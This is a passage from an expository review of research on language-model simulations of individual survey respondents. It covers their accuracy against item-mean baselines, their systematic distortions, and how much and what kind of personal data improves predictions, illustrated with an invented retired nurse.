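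Peng and colleagues conclude that simulations are somewhat better at ranking people than at reproducing their individual answers. Even a weak ranking could help a charity raise more money if it wants to write to the thousand likeliest donors on a list of ten thousand. A ranking is less useful to an assistant that works for one person, because knowing that a retired nurse is probably keener on a policy than her neighbour doesn't show whether she supports or opposes it.

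### What new questions add

Most of the held-out questions in the first test came from famous experiments. Descriptions of these experiments were very likely in the language model's training data, so the model can predict the usual outcomes from memory. Peng and colleagues found signs of this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected for them. The simulations showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but failed to show one in a newly designed experiment.

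New questions are also closer to what an assistant would face. It can look up the nurse's answer if she has already told it what she thinks, but it must predict her answer to a question nobody has asked her, such as whether she would mind a clinic using software to choose which job applicants to interview.

Despite this, accuracy on the new questions was slightly higher, at about 75% compared with about 72% in the first test. The margin over random guessing was nearly the same, at 12.5 points in the first test and 11.9 in the new studies. The comparison is rough because the questions, the model and the averaging method all differed, but it suggests that the simulations did not get much worse between the two papers. The apparent knowledge of individuals in the first paper was probably mostly knowledge of how people in general answer.

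Participants answered the new questions only once, so there is no retest figure to compare with these scores. Some of the gap between people and their simulations must be noise that no model could predict, but noise can't plausibly explain most of it. The best possible correlation is the square root of the answers' reliability, so 0.197 would be a perfect result only if that reliability were about 0.04, which would make the answers almost pure noise. If the new questions were about as reliable as the repeated Twin-2K-500 items that Ahn and colleagues analysed (0.612), a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of 0.78, and the simulations would have achieved a quarter of that.

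### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then searched the errors for patterns and found five. These patterns are less certain than the main scores because the researchers had not predicted them, though earlier studies of simulated respondents had reported similar problems.

The simulations were too much alike, their answers varying less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The five hundred survey answers changed the model's responses, but not enough to bring them closer to the person's than to those it gave with no personal data. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, a full simulation's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the model's answer without personal data and by 0.252 from the real person's answer.

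Part of this lower variation is sensible, because people's answers are noisy and a forecaster who knows little about a person should stay close to the average. If predictions correlate with answers at only 0.2, the squared error is smallest when the predictions vary a fifth as much as the answers. Peng and colleagues propose the spread of human answers as a target for future simulations. That target suits a researcher who wants a realistic crowd, but it could make predictions about the nurse worse, because a simulation that gave more distinctive answers without drawing on better information would make larger errors.

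The simulations also relied on stereotypes. Answers based on the full record differed from answers based on demographics by only 0.132, less than they differed from the no-data answers or from the people's own answers. Peng and colleagues infer that the model relied heavily on facts such as age and party and made little use of the other survey answers. It would predict the same answers for the nurse as for a typical churchgoing woman of her age, whatever else she had said about herself.

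Peng and colleagues also used XGBoost, a standard statistical learning method, to predict the same outcomes from the same records. It too was only slightly more accurate with the full record than with demographics alone. Perhaps the other answers held little information that could improve predictions on these subjects, in which case the language model lost little accuracy by staying near the demographic guess.

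Simulations also tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. To separate these influences, Peng and colleagues trained a model to predict a simulation's accuracy from the person's demographics, then changed one characteristic at a time. They think it plausible that language models learn from more text by and about educated and moderate people. The scoring may also contribute, because people with strong views choose the ends of a scale, and a cautious guess near the middle is furthest from their answer. Without a retest, we can't tell whether some groups were harder to predict because they answered less consistently. Whatever the cause, if the nurse goes to church three times a week, her simulation is probably less accurate than that of an otherwise similar woman who goes occasionally.

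Surveys of simulated people have a related problem, although they aim to estimate what a population thinks. In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, which tested whether AI-generated survey data could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Simulated Republicans, for example, might agree with one another more, and disagree with Democrats more, than real Republicans do.

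*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) also found large errors about groups. The study had three leading models answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income and employment, and compared the results with ten American and Canadian surveys. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

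Neither Pew nor Ratto measured how well a model predicts one person. A model could be wrong about Republicans on average and still be right about a particular Republican whose answers it was given. But both Ratto and Peng's team found larger errors for people with less schooling and less money, using different surveys and methods, so the gap is less likely to be specific to the Twin-2K-500 sample.

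The simulations' political and social opinions were often skewed in one direction. In the first test, about 45% of participants supported deporting more people staying in the United States illegally, but only 26% of their simulations did. In the later studies, the simulations trusted other people more than the participants did, were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. An assistant with this kind of skew would misjudge the nurse in the same direction every time she let it answer for her, so its errors wouldn't cancel out as random ones would. A higher correlation wouldn't show that the skew had gone, because correlation isn't affected by an error that everybody's predictions share.

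The last of the five distortions is excessive rationality. One question in the first test asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The correct answer, 54, was given by 98.8% of the simulations but only about 10% of the people. The model failed to predict that most people would get the question wrong.

Errors of this kind matter more when the question involves a value. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to protect against a flu that kills 10% of those affected. About 45% of participants refused, compared with 4% of simulations. Psychologists class the refusal as omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting. Some people may refuse because they misjudge the odds. Others may believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, a view philosophers have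 long defended. A simulation that accepts the vaccine for someone with this view misrepresents her values by applying a calculation she rejects.

### Whether a better method would have helped

Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives in case the poor results were specific to one model and one prompt. They ran the simulations on GPT-5, DeepSeek, several of Google's Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. They also tried Centaur, which other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments, but it did worse than GPT. Ordinary GPT-4.1 did best overall when its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, was lowered to zero. This raised the correlation to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752.

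Changing the input made little difference either. A summary of about 13,000 characters did about as well as the full record, which was ten times as long. The summary replaced long lists of answers with scores, such as a person's percentile on each Big Five trait. Toubia and colleagues had tried more than a dozen variations in the first test, such as asking the model to reason before answering, and the ones they report in detail all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. An earlier version of their paper, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), lists a score of 69.6% for a model fine-tuned on 500 training samples, slightly lower than the same model's score with a plain prompt.

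GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were more capable than GPT-4.1 at most things but produced no better simulations. This suggests that general ability was not the limiting factor, though developers have released stronger models since these tests.

Peng and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model for each of 106 outcomes, using other participants' answers to the same question. The language model was given no one's answers to that question, yet its correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people, a good result for a method that needs no new data. Its accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on only about 75 people.

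XGBoost's correlation was still below 0.29 when it was trained on 650 people. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the records contain little information about how a person will answer these particular questions, and suggest that psychologists may need to develop new measures. They may be right, but this result isn't an upper limit on what the records can predict. XGBoost had to learn how hundreds of answers relate to an outcome from a few hundred examples, and with many thousands it might have found patterns it missed. The safest conclusion is that the records contain somewhat more information than the language model extracted, and that nobody yet knows how much more.

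A simulation would be easier to use if people could tell where it was likely to go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to estimate the results of five of the experiments for people and for simulations. The range of their estimates contained the true effect among people in all five experiments, but the effect among simulations in only two.

Across the 19 studies, correlations were higher on average for cognitive questions, for questions about how people deal with technology, and for social questions about conflict, helping others and personality. They were lower for politics and for subjects on which one answer sounds more respectable than another. On those subjects, the simulations seemed biased toward the more respectable answer. On this evidence, a simulation of the nurse would predict how she handles a quarrel with a colleague better than it would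 predict what she thinks about welfare.

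## Separating knowledge of a person from knowledge of the average answer

Anyone can predict the retired nurse's answers to a questionnaire without knowing anything about her, by giving the average of other people's answers to each item. Ahn and colleagues call this the item-mean baseline and found that it was 75.6% accurate on the questions from the first Twin-2K-500 test. The simulations, which had hundreds of each person's other answers to work from, were 72.7% accurate, and people's own repeat answers were 81.6% accurate.

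Dividing by that last figure gives the simulations a normalized accuracy of 89.0% and the baseline 92.6%. (The first is slightly higher than the 88% in the original test because Ahn and colleagues had to reconstruct the scoring.) A score near 90% therefore doesn't show that a simulation closely copies a person, since the baseline scores higher without being able to tell the nurse from her neighbour. A method shows knowledge of individuals only by scoring above the baseline, which on these questions is only about six percentage points below people's own repeat answers.

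Predictions can also correlate well with one person's answers across questions without reflecting any knowledge of that person. In Peng and colleagues' new studies, a person's answers correlated on average at 0.35 with the simulation's predictions and at 0.42 with other people's average answers.

Ahn and colleagues calculated the baseline by dividing the participants into five groups and predicting each group's answers from the averages of the other four, so nobody's own answer helped to predict it. The baseline still has an advantage over the language model because it uses other people's answers to the question being predicted, and the model does not. The baseline therefore cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has asked yet, but it shows how accurate predictions can be without any information about the person.

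The language model has to guess the average answer, and its guesses are imperfect. According to an earlier version of Peng's paper, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the simulations' average answers were about as far off as the average of a ten-person sample would be. A simulation can therefore do worse than the baseline because it misjudges the average, even if it has learned something about the person it simulates. Accuracy reflects both kinds of knowledge, and most researchers haven't tried to separate them. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported the baseline.

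### Splitting answers by hand

Ahn and colleagues' method removes the average before scoring. In an invented example, the nurse, her neighbour and her daughter each rate three proposals from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for), then again a month later.

| | Raise welfare spending | Allow the speech against religion | Ban phones in schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2, then 0 | 5, then 7 | 5, then 5 |
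| Neighbour | 5, then 7 | 5, then 5 | 8, then 6 |
| Daughter | 5, then 5 | 8, then 6 | 2, then 4 |
| Item mean | 4 both times | 6 both times | 5 both times |

Subtracting the item mean from every answer leaves the deviations. The last column averages each person's three deviations.

| | Welfare | Speech | Phones | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −2, then −4 | −1, then +1 | 0, then 0 | −1 both times |
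| Neighbour | +1, then +3 | −1, then −1 | +3, then +1 | +1 both times |
| Daughter | +1, then +1 | +2, then 0 | −3, then −1 | 0 both times |

In the classical reliability model, whatever the two sets of deviations share counts as stable signal, and the rest is noise. Multiplying each first deviation by the matching second one and adding up the nine products gives 18, including −2 × −4 = 8 from the nurse's welfare ratings. In each set, the squared deviations add up to 30, so the stable share is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, and the remaining 40% is noise.

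The stable signal has two parts. The first is the person signal, which is each person's general tendency to rate things high or low. Both times, the nurse's ratings average one point below the overall average and her neighbour's one point above. Multiplying each person's difference from the overall average the first time by their difference the second time, and counting the result once for each of the three items, gives 3 × (1 + 1 + 0) = 6, or 20% of the 30. The remaining 12 of the 18, or 40% of the 30, is person-by-item signal. For instance, the nurse rates welfare even lower than her general tendency predicts, by one point the first time and three the second.

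Ahn and colleagues use the same logic, but they estimate these shares by fitting a statistical model to all the answers at once, which also works when only some people answered an item.

To score a simulation, they subtract the human item means from its predictions too, correlate the predicted deviations with the real ones over every person and item, and square the result:

score = (correlation of predicted and real deviations)²

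If a model predicts the item mean for everyone, it has no deviations to correlate and gets no credit. A model that predicted every stable part perfectly would score the stable share, 60% in the example. Halving all of a simulation's deviations doesn't change the correlation, so the narrow spread of simulated answers can't by itself explain a low score.

Suppose a simulation has learned something about the three women's views on welfare and nothing else. It predicts 3 for the nurse, 4 for the neighbour and 5 for the daughter on the welfare item, and predicts the item mean for everyone on the other two. It scores 86.7% for closeness to the first set of answers. The second set of answers also scores 86.7%, so the simulation's normalized accuracy is a perfect 1. But predicting the item mean for everything scores 84.4%, or 97% of retest accuracy. The simulation's score on deviations is 15%, a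 quarter of what is possible, which describes it far better than its normalized accuracy does.

### How much of a person the simulations capture

Ahn and colleagues applied the split to 49 items from Twin-2K-500 that had an ordered scale with fixed ends, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8%. The stable part consisted of 54.8 percentage points of person-by-item signal and 6.4 points of general tendency. About 90% of the stable variation between people on these items therefore came from how they answered particular questions.

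The simulations scored 5.28% out of a possible 61.2%. People's own earlier answers would score about 37%, the square of their retest correlation of 0.612. So most of what the simulations missed was not noise, and much of it could be predicted from a person's earlier answer to the same question.

The simulations recovered about 32% of the stable signal in a person's general tendency, but only about 10% of the stable person-by-item signal. An earlier answer to the same item recovered 88% of the first and 58% of the second. The 58% is well below 100% because the earlier answer is itself noisy. A language model given hundreds of facts about the nurse can thus predict to some extent whether she tends to answer high or low, but it predicts much less well where she departs from that habit.

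Three other data sets gave similar results. One was Peng and colleagues' collection of new studies. Another was the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey for which earlier researchers had published predictions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The last was SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. Its creators had fine-tuned an open model on 170 of them, and Ahn and colleagues scored that model on the other 40.

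| Data set | Simulation's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Score on deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.28% |
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.44% |
| ANES | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.83% |

Accuracy is defined differently from row to row, so the figures can be compared across a row but not down a column. The ANES result is based on only four items.

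The scores are small, but they do reflect information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions for Peng's studies among the people in each study 10,000 times. The score never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.44% when each prediction was matched to the right person. Differences between versions of a question can't explain much of the result, since the same model scored only 0.10% when it had no information about the participants.

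Peng's studies had no retest, so Ahn and colleagues used the 61.2% from Twin-2K-500 and estimated that the simulations recovered 9.0% of the person-by-item signal. The new questions may have been less reliable, but even if people's repeat answers had correlated at only 0.3, the recovered share would be about 26%, leaving most of the signal unexplained. The score rises from 4.44% to 5.70% if the model's own average is subtracted from its predictions, so that its errors about the human average don't count.

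Some researchers have found even weaker links to individuals. Ahn and colleagues cite a median correlation across people of 0.028, which is less than 0.1% when squared. The figure comes from *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which argues that a simulation needs more than realistic behaviour to replace human answers in a study.

### Policies compared with other questions

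The average of about a tenth combines sets of items that differ sharply. Ten of the Twin-2K-500 items asked people how strongly they supported particular policies, and another ten asked them to estimate what percentage of the public supported each one. The remaining 29 came mostly from experiments on judgment and decision-making. The table gives person-by-item signal as a percentage of the variation in deviations within each set.

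| Items | Signal present | Recovered by simulation | Recovered by earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Other 29 items | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The simulations recovered roughly a quarter of the signal on people's own policy views but under 1% on the 29 other items. Those items were still predictable, since almost as much of their variation was stable as for the policy views, and people's earlier answers recovered about half of that stable variation.

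Of these items, policy views are the closest to values. If the nurse ranks tradition above equality, it will show in the policies she supports more or less than other people do. Her general tendency to give high or low ratings is weak evidence of that ranking. On policy questions, which an assistant would most need to get right, a simulation does far better than it does overall, though it still misses about three quarters of what is stable and specific to a person.

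However, political views are not always easier to predict. In Peng's studies, the correlations for politics were low. The ten policies may have been easier because they were public controversies, where party and ideology are a good guide to a person's views, whereas Peng's studies included less familiar choices, such as political donations.

If models rely mainly on party and ideology, some of the signal they recover isn't very individual. "Person-by-item" signal includes any difference between people that varies from question to question, even one shared by a whole group. Suppose every Republican in a sample wants less welfare and more border control, and every Democrat wants the reverse. A model given only people's parties would recover a great deal of person-by-item signal without being able to tell two Republicans apart. In Peng's studies, simulations given only demographic facts, including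 party, recovered 3.1 percentage points of this signal, compared with 4.3 for simulations given the full record. The ANES results fit this pattern. GPT-3 scored 19% on party identification and 21% on ideology, but 0.05% on patriotism.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* reports that, across three families of models and three American surveys, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. A simulation that relies this heavily on party will be right about many people's policy views but confidently wrong about those who disagree with their side, including the nurse if she is a Democrat who wants welfare cut because of her brother.

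### Whether the conclusion holds more widely

Ahn and colleagues present strong evidence that the simulations they examined mostly reproduce item means. It is less clear how far this conclusion extends to simulations of people's values. Most of the Twin-2K-500 items had little to do with values, and someone may answer a judgment puzzle the same way twice because of a habit of arithmetic. The score also depends heavily on which items are included. It was 14% for the 16 Twin-2K-500 items on a 1-to-5 scale and under 1% for the ten on a 0-to-100 scale, which were guesses about public opinion.

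Most of the scores also come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Within that group, more capable models did no better on this score than on Peng's own, but nobody has run the test on the strongest models of late 2026.

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that simulations can do more than predict the average answer. In the 2026 revision of their study, they rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, and compared them with a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone, the equivalent of the item mean for questions with fixed options. On 150 General Social Survey items, the baseline was right 59.3% of the time, and simulations given both the interview and the survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. People's own answers two weeks later matched their original answers 79.5% of the time.

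The usual ratio divides the simulations' 72.8% accuracy by the 79.5% retest agreement, which gives 0.92. Measured from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer instead of from zero, the simulations covered about two thirds of the distance to retest agreement (13.5 of 20.2 points). That is lower than 0.92 but still reflects real knowledge of individuals. The same correction lowers the score much more for simulations given only demographics. Their 60.4% accuracy gives a ratio of 0.76 but covers only about 5% of the distance.

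For 200 of the participants, Park and colleagues also had the model give a probability for each possible answer, and measured error as the squared difference between these probabilities and the person's actual choice. Simulations with both interview and survey data had 28% less error than forecasting the sample's overall split of answers for everyone. Simulations with only demographics had 3% less. This score differs from Ahn's, but both leave out credit for predicting what people in general would say, and 28% is a much better result than 5%.

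The newer model explains only part of the difference. With GPT-4o, which is older than the models in Ahn's main comparisons, the simulations already reached 68.3%, nine points above guessing the most common answer. How closely the data match the questions probably matters more. The General Social Survey mainly covers attitudes, beliefs and circumstances, and the simulations had the person's answers to many related questions and an interview covering politics, religion, race and money. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained the answer to about one scored item in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten more.

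When the same participants played economic games for real money, the advantage vanished. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample mean for everyone and 0.21 for people's own repeat choices. The correlation between each person's five choices and the simulation's was 0.45, but much of that comes from predicting which games draw larger amounts. Across people within a single game, the correlation averaged 0.11, against 0.44 for people's own repeat choices. Simulations given only demographics had a correlation of 0.56 across each person's five choices and 0.04 across people within a game. A simulation may therefore predict the nurse's views on charity well but be almost no help in predicting how much she will give away.

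No one appears to have measured how much of the success of Park's simulations came from capturing general tendencies and how much from capturing how a particular person differs on particular items. Researchers can apply for access to the survey answers and the simulated answers, so the calculation should be possible even though the interviews are private. One result suggests that the simulations captured more than people's demographic groups. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the real person on 73% of items and with a demographics-only simulation on 69%. Where they differed from the demographics-only simulation, they matched the person 64% of the time.

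### Missing information or unused information

A simulation can miss the nurse's view of welfare because her record contains nothing relevant, or because the record includes the remark about her brother but the model fails to connect it to welfare. Ahn and colleagues say that their comparison of policy questions with other questions can't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters in practice because the first problem calls for more or better questions and the second for a better model.

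In Twin-2K-500, the language model failed to use at least some of the information in participants' records. It scored 5.28%, while a simple regression scored 15.35% from the same records. But the regression was trained on other participants' answers to the same items, and without those answers the language model may have had no way to work out which details mattered. The regression still captured only a quarter of the stable signal.

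Other records contain almost no information about how a person will answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items about their performance, engagement with work and attitudes to change. They gave 14 language models eleven facts about each of 100 employees, such as age, position and sector, and had the models return a probability for every point on the answer scale. All 14 predicted individuals' answers less well than the frequencies of other employees' answers did. A regression on the same eleven facts improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%. The regression was fitted to only 163 people and may have missed something, but such a profile evidently contains so little information about a person's answers that a better model could not improve much on this result.

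Researchers could tell the explanations apart by adding a useful fact to the record and checking whether the prediction improves. For example, they could give a simulation the nurse's earlier answer to the same item. If the model then recovered about 58% of the person-by-item signal, as the earlier answer does on its own, it could clearly use relevant information, and its original failure would look more like a lack of data. They could then replace the answer with a less obvious clue, such as the story about her brother, to see how well the model can infer the answer from it.

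Existing interviews allow a similar test without added information. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues have already labelled whether the interview states or implies the answer to each scored item. If a simulation errs mostly on items the transcript doesn't cover, a few well-chosen questions should improve it. If it also errs on items the transcript does answer, interviewing the nurse for another two hours may help little.

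## How accuracy changes with more data about a person

On ordinary survey questions, a simulation built from about 24 minutes' worth of a two-hour interview has most of the accuracy of one built from the whole interview. Beyond that, accuracy depends less on how much the person says than on whether any of it is relevant to the question and whether the model has also learned from other people's answers to the same question.

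### Amount

Park and colleagues tested how much of a two-hour interview their simulations needed. They randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, equivalent to 96 minutes, and had the model answer the General Social Survey from the rest. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Simulations given only demographics scored 60.4%, so a fifth of the transcript preserved about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics. In the 2024 version of the study, which used the older GPT-4o, the same cut lowered normalized accuracy from 0.85 to 0.79, roughly twice the drop in the new version.

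A real 24-minute interview might do worse than a randomly shortened transcript. Random deletion leaves fragments from every part of the conversation, so the nurse's shortened transcript would probably still mention her church, her work and her politics. The interviewer, following a script, starts by asking for the person's life story, so an interview that stopped after 24 minutes might not have got past her childhood.

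The exact words people used mattered little. Simulations still scored 68.7% when a language model summarized each interview transcript as bullet points. Adding survey answers to the interviews helped more, and simulations built from both scored 72.8%. Those built from survey answers alone scored 69.3%, almost the same as those built from interviews alone. The two sources partly filled each other's gaps, since interviews gave better predictions about work, religion and well-being, and surveys gave better predictions about attitudes.

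Accuracy appears to rise steeply and then flatten across the scores for demographics, a fifth of the interview, the full interview, and the interview with survey answers. But there are only four scores, and only the middle two differ purely in the length of the interview.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, varied the amount of data in more steps. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984, and simulated how 500 of its members would answer 183 held-out questions. Each simulation started with 38 background facts about the person, and the researchers then added the person's other answers in four batches of 182. They ran three open-weight models, each in four versions that differed in how the prompt presented the answers and whether the model reasoned before replying. The table averages all twelve results at each step.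 Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers.

| Answers added to the background facts | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 0.29 |
| 182 | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| 364 | 71.2% | 0.42 |
| 546 | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 728 | 73.9% | 0.51 |

This curve has a different shape from the one in Park's study. The first 182 answers did not improve accuracy, and most of the improvement came from the next two batches. Kinzinger and Hartmann ordered the questions by how evenly people's answers were spread over the options, reasoning that a question everybody answers alike reveals little about anyone. Adding questions in random order worked just as well, although their reasoning is sensible.

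One likely explanation is that the held-out questions were a random sample of the same questionnaire. Each new batch therefore raised the chance that the prompt included an answer closely related to the question being predicted, such as one about rent when the question was about housing costs. If so, the curve mostly reflects how much of the questionnaire the prompt covered. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test this, but they mention selecting what to include by its relevance to the question as an alternative.

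Their results are also a weak guide to values. The questions mainly covered jobs, housing, income and migration, and only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. Facts about a household tend to predict one another better than opinions do. That may be why the correlation rose by 0.22 here but by only 0.05 when Peng's team added hundreds of survey answers to demographics.

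Psychologists have a formula for how quickly extra questions should pay off if they all measure the same thing. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910. For a total score made up of *k* items whose average correlation with each other is *r*:

reliability of the total = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If every item has a variance of 1, the variance of the total is k + k(k − 1)r, because each item contributes 1 and each pair of items contributes its correlation twice. The part of the total that reflects the shared trait has a variance of k²r. Dividing k²r by the variance of the total gives the formula.

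Attitude and personality items often correlate only weakly with each other. If the average correlation is 0.2, it takes 16 items to reach a reliability of 0.8, 36 to reach 0.9 and 76 to reach 0.95, so each halving of the remaining error takes about twice as many items. For a single broad trait, such as how religious someone is, half an hour of questions should be plenty.

The formula doesn't help with her view of welfare, because it treats whatever is peculiar to one item as error that will average out, and here the researcher wants to predict the peculiar part. Suppose that 20% of the variation in answers to the welfare item comes from a general trait, such as conservatism, 40% comes from settled views about welfare in particular, and the rest is noise. Thirty-six questions about conservatism would then predict people's answers to the welfare item with a correlation of √(0.2 × 0.9), or 0.42,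 and a thousand such questions could not raise it above √0.2, or 0.45. People's earlier answers to the welfare item would reach 0.6, so one direct question would predict better than any number of questions about conservatism.

This example is close to the real data. In the Twin-2K-500 answers that Ahn and colleagues analysed, about nine tenths of the stable differences between people were specific to particular questions (person-by-item signal).

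The amount of data needed therefore grows with the number of separate things being modeled. Ten unrelated traits would take 360 items at the rate above. The 19 values in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's questionnaire would take 684, or 171 with better items that correlated at 0.5. At that correlation, the questionnaire's three items per value would give each value a reliability of at most 0.75. Real values overlap, so an answer about tradition also provides some information about conformity, and the true totals should be lower. But when the nurse has a view that doesn't follow from any general trait, a model needs data on that view, and a year of conversation about other things may not supply it.

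### Relevance

If that is right, a short record of relevant answers should do about as well as a long one. Zhang and Ma found this for personality. They had several language models predict people's answers to Big Five questionnaires from different selections of personal data. The full record generally gave the best results, but a subset chosen for its relevance to the Big Five did nearly as well and occasionally better. Demographics alone gave lower correlations. In a second experiment, models did worst when given only the person's memories of the COVID pandemic, which are personal and presumably vivid but not much help in predicting traits such as tidiness.

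Personality traits are an easy case because each trait affects many answers, so a modest number of answers is enough to measure it. The researchers also knew in advance what they would predict, whereas when an assistant first starts working with the nurse, it is unclear which of her opinions the assistant will need. The relevant subset in the second experiment consisted of features that correlated above 0.5 with the traits, and finding those features requires data on other people.

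*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) deals more directly with values. The study used a language model to rewrite the survey records of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 as three-part profiles describing who each person is, how they make decisions, and what they value. The values part included budget, attitude to risk, generosity and earlier answers about what the person would pay for things. Two small OpenAI models' predictions were 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate with the profiles than with the raw records.

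Most of this gain came from the part on what the person values. Adding it to the other two parts improved predictions of whether people would buy a product at a given price by 3.4 points with one model and 2.6 with the other. It made almost no difference to predictions about biases in judgment. Ye and colleagues point out that they didn't compare it with other text of the same length, so extra information of any kind might have helped. But extra information of any kind should also have improved the predictions about biases. It seems more likely that knowing how someone feels about spending helps predict what they will buy and not much else.

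The gains are small, though, and they depend on how the scores are averaged. Price questions made up a third of all scored items. When each of the 17 tasks counts equally, only one of the two models still has a statistically significant overall advantage over the raw record.

Another way to supply relevant data is to search a person's record for answers related to each new question. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. The study used 500 people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 to predict their answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023, on subjects such as health, politics, religion and personality. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 picked the exact option the person had chosen.

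| Information given to the model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% |
| Background facts and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the questions | 53.1% |

All the personal data together added 5.3 points, more than half of which came from the background facts. Retrieving related answers added one point. Searching for answers with a similar meaning gave almost the same accuracy as searching only for shared words, which scored 52.9%.

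This is only limited support for relevance, because the retrieved answers also made the prompt longer, and the summary already drew on the same record. The one-off surveys also covered different subjects from the regular questionnaires, so even the closest earlier answer may often not have been closely related to the new question. Jia and colleagues found that predictions were worst for people with rare patterns of answers. Personal data would be most valuable for these people, because the usual answer is the poorest guide to theirs.

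The most relevant thing a record can contain is the person's own answer to the question being predicted. Including it spoils a test of prediction, but the nurse would want an assistant to remember what she said about welfare. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, recommends comparing the cost of collecting rich data with the cost of asking people the question. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They think this is worthwhile when a simulation will serve many purposes within the subjects the interview covered, but not when, for instance, the interview is about fashion and the task is about exercise.

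Extra data can even make predictions worse. In one study from *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) gave a model each respondent's voting record and opinion of President Trump's tariffs as well as demographics. Estimates of how people would vote in the midterm elections improved, but estimates of Trump's approval rating got worse. The report comes from Verasight, a polling company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result. It also mostly concerns errors in population estimates, and the researchers changed the model and the prompt along with the data. Still, they offer a plausible explanation, which is that a prompted language model has to guess how opinions on tariffs relate to approval of the president, whereas a regression learns this from past respondents.

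### Other people's answers

To predict the nurse's view of welfare spending, a model needs the usual answer to the question, some facts about her, and an idea of how those facts relate to the answer. Only the facts have to come from her. If a thousand other people have described their lives and answered the same question, the model can learn the rest from them, including how much less spending people want when they have a relative they think could work. One remark from the nurse about such a relative is then enough for a fair guess.

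The regression that outscored the prompted language model on Twin-2K-500, by 15.35% to 5.28% on deviations from the item mean, could also learn from other people's answers to the same question. Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method that weights each piece of information and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. For each item, they fitted the weights on some participants and predicted the answers of others from their survey records. On the new studies by Peng's team, the regression scored 9.00% and the language model 4.44%. Information about a person therefore explained two to three times as much when the method could also learn from other people's answers.

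Other people's answers are no substitute for data about the person, however. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on most of their participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups so that everyone was tested once. With a person's interview and survey answers, the model was 69.0% accurate before fine-tuning and 75.2% accurate afterwards, nearly four fifths of the way from always guessing the most common answer (59.3%) to retest agreement (79.5%). When they fine-tuned the same model with only demographics about each person, it reached 62.2%, just 2.9 points better than guessing the most common answer, despite having been trained on a thousand people's answers.

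Decision trees, a simpler method, reached 72.6% when trained on demographics and other survey answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost exactly the same when prompted with interviews and surveys, without any training on the target questions. A strong language model can evidently use general knowledge to make up for some of the missing answers, at least on a survey about familiar public issues.

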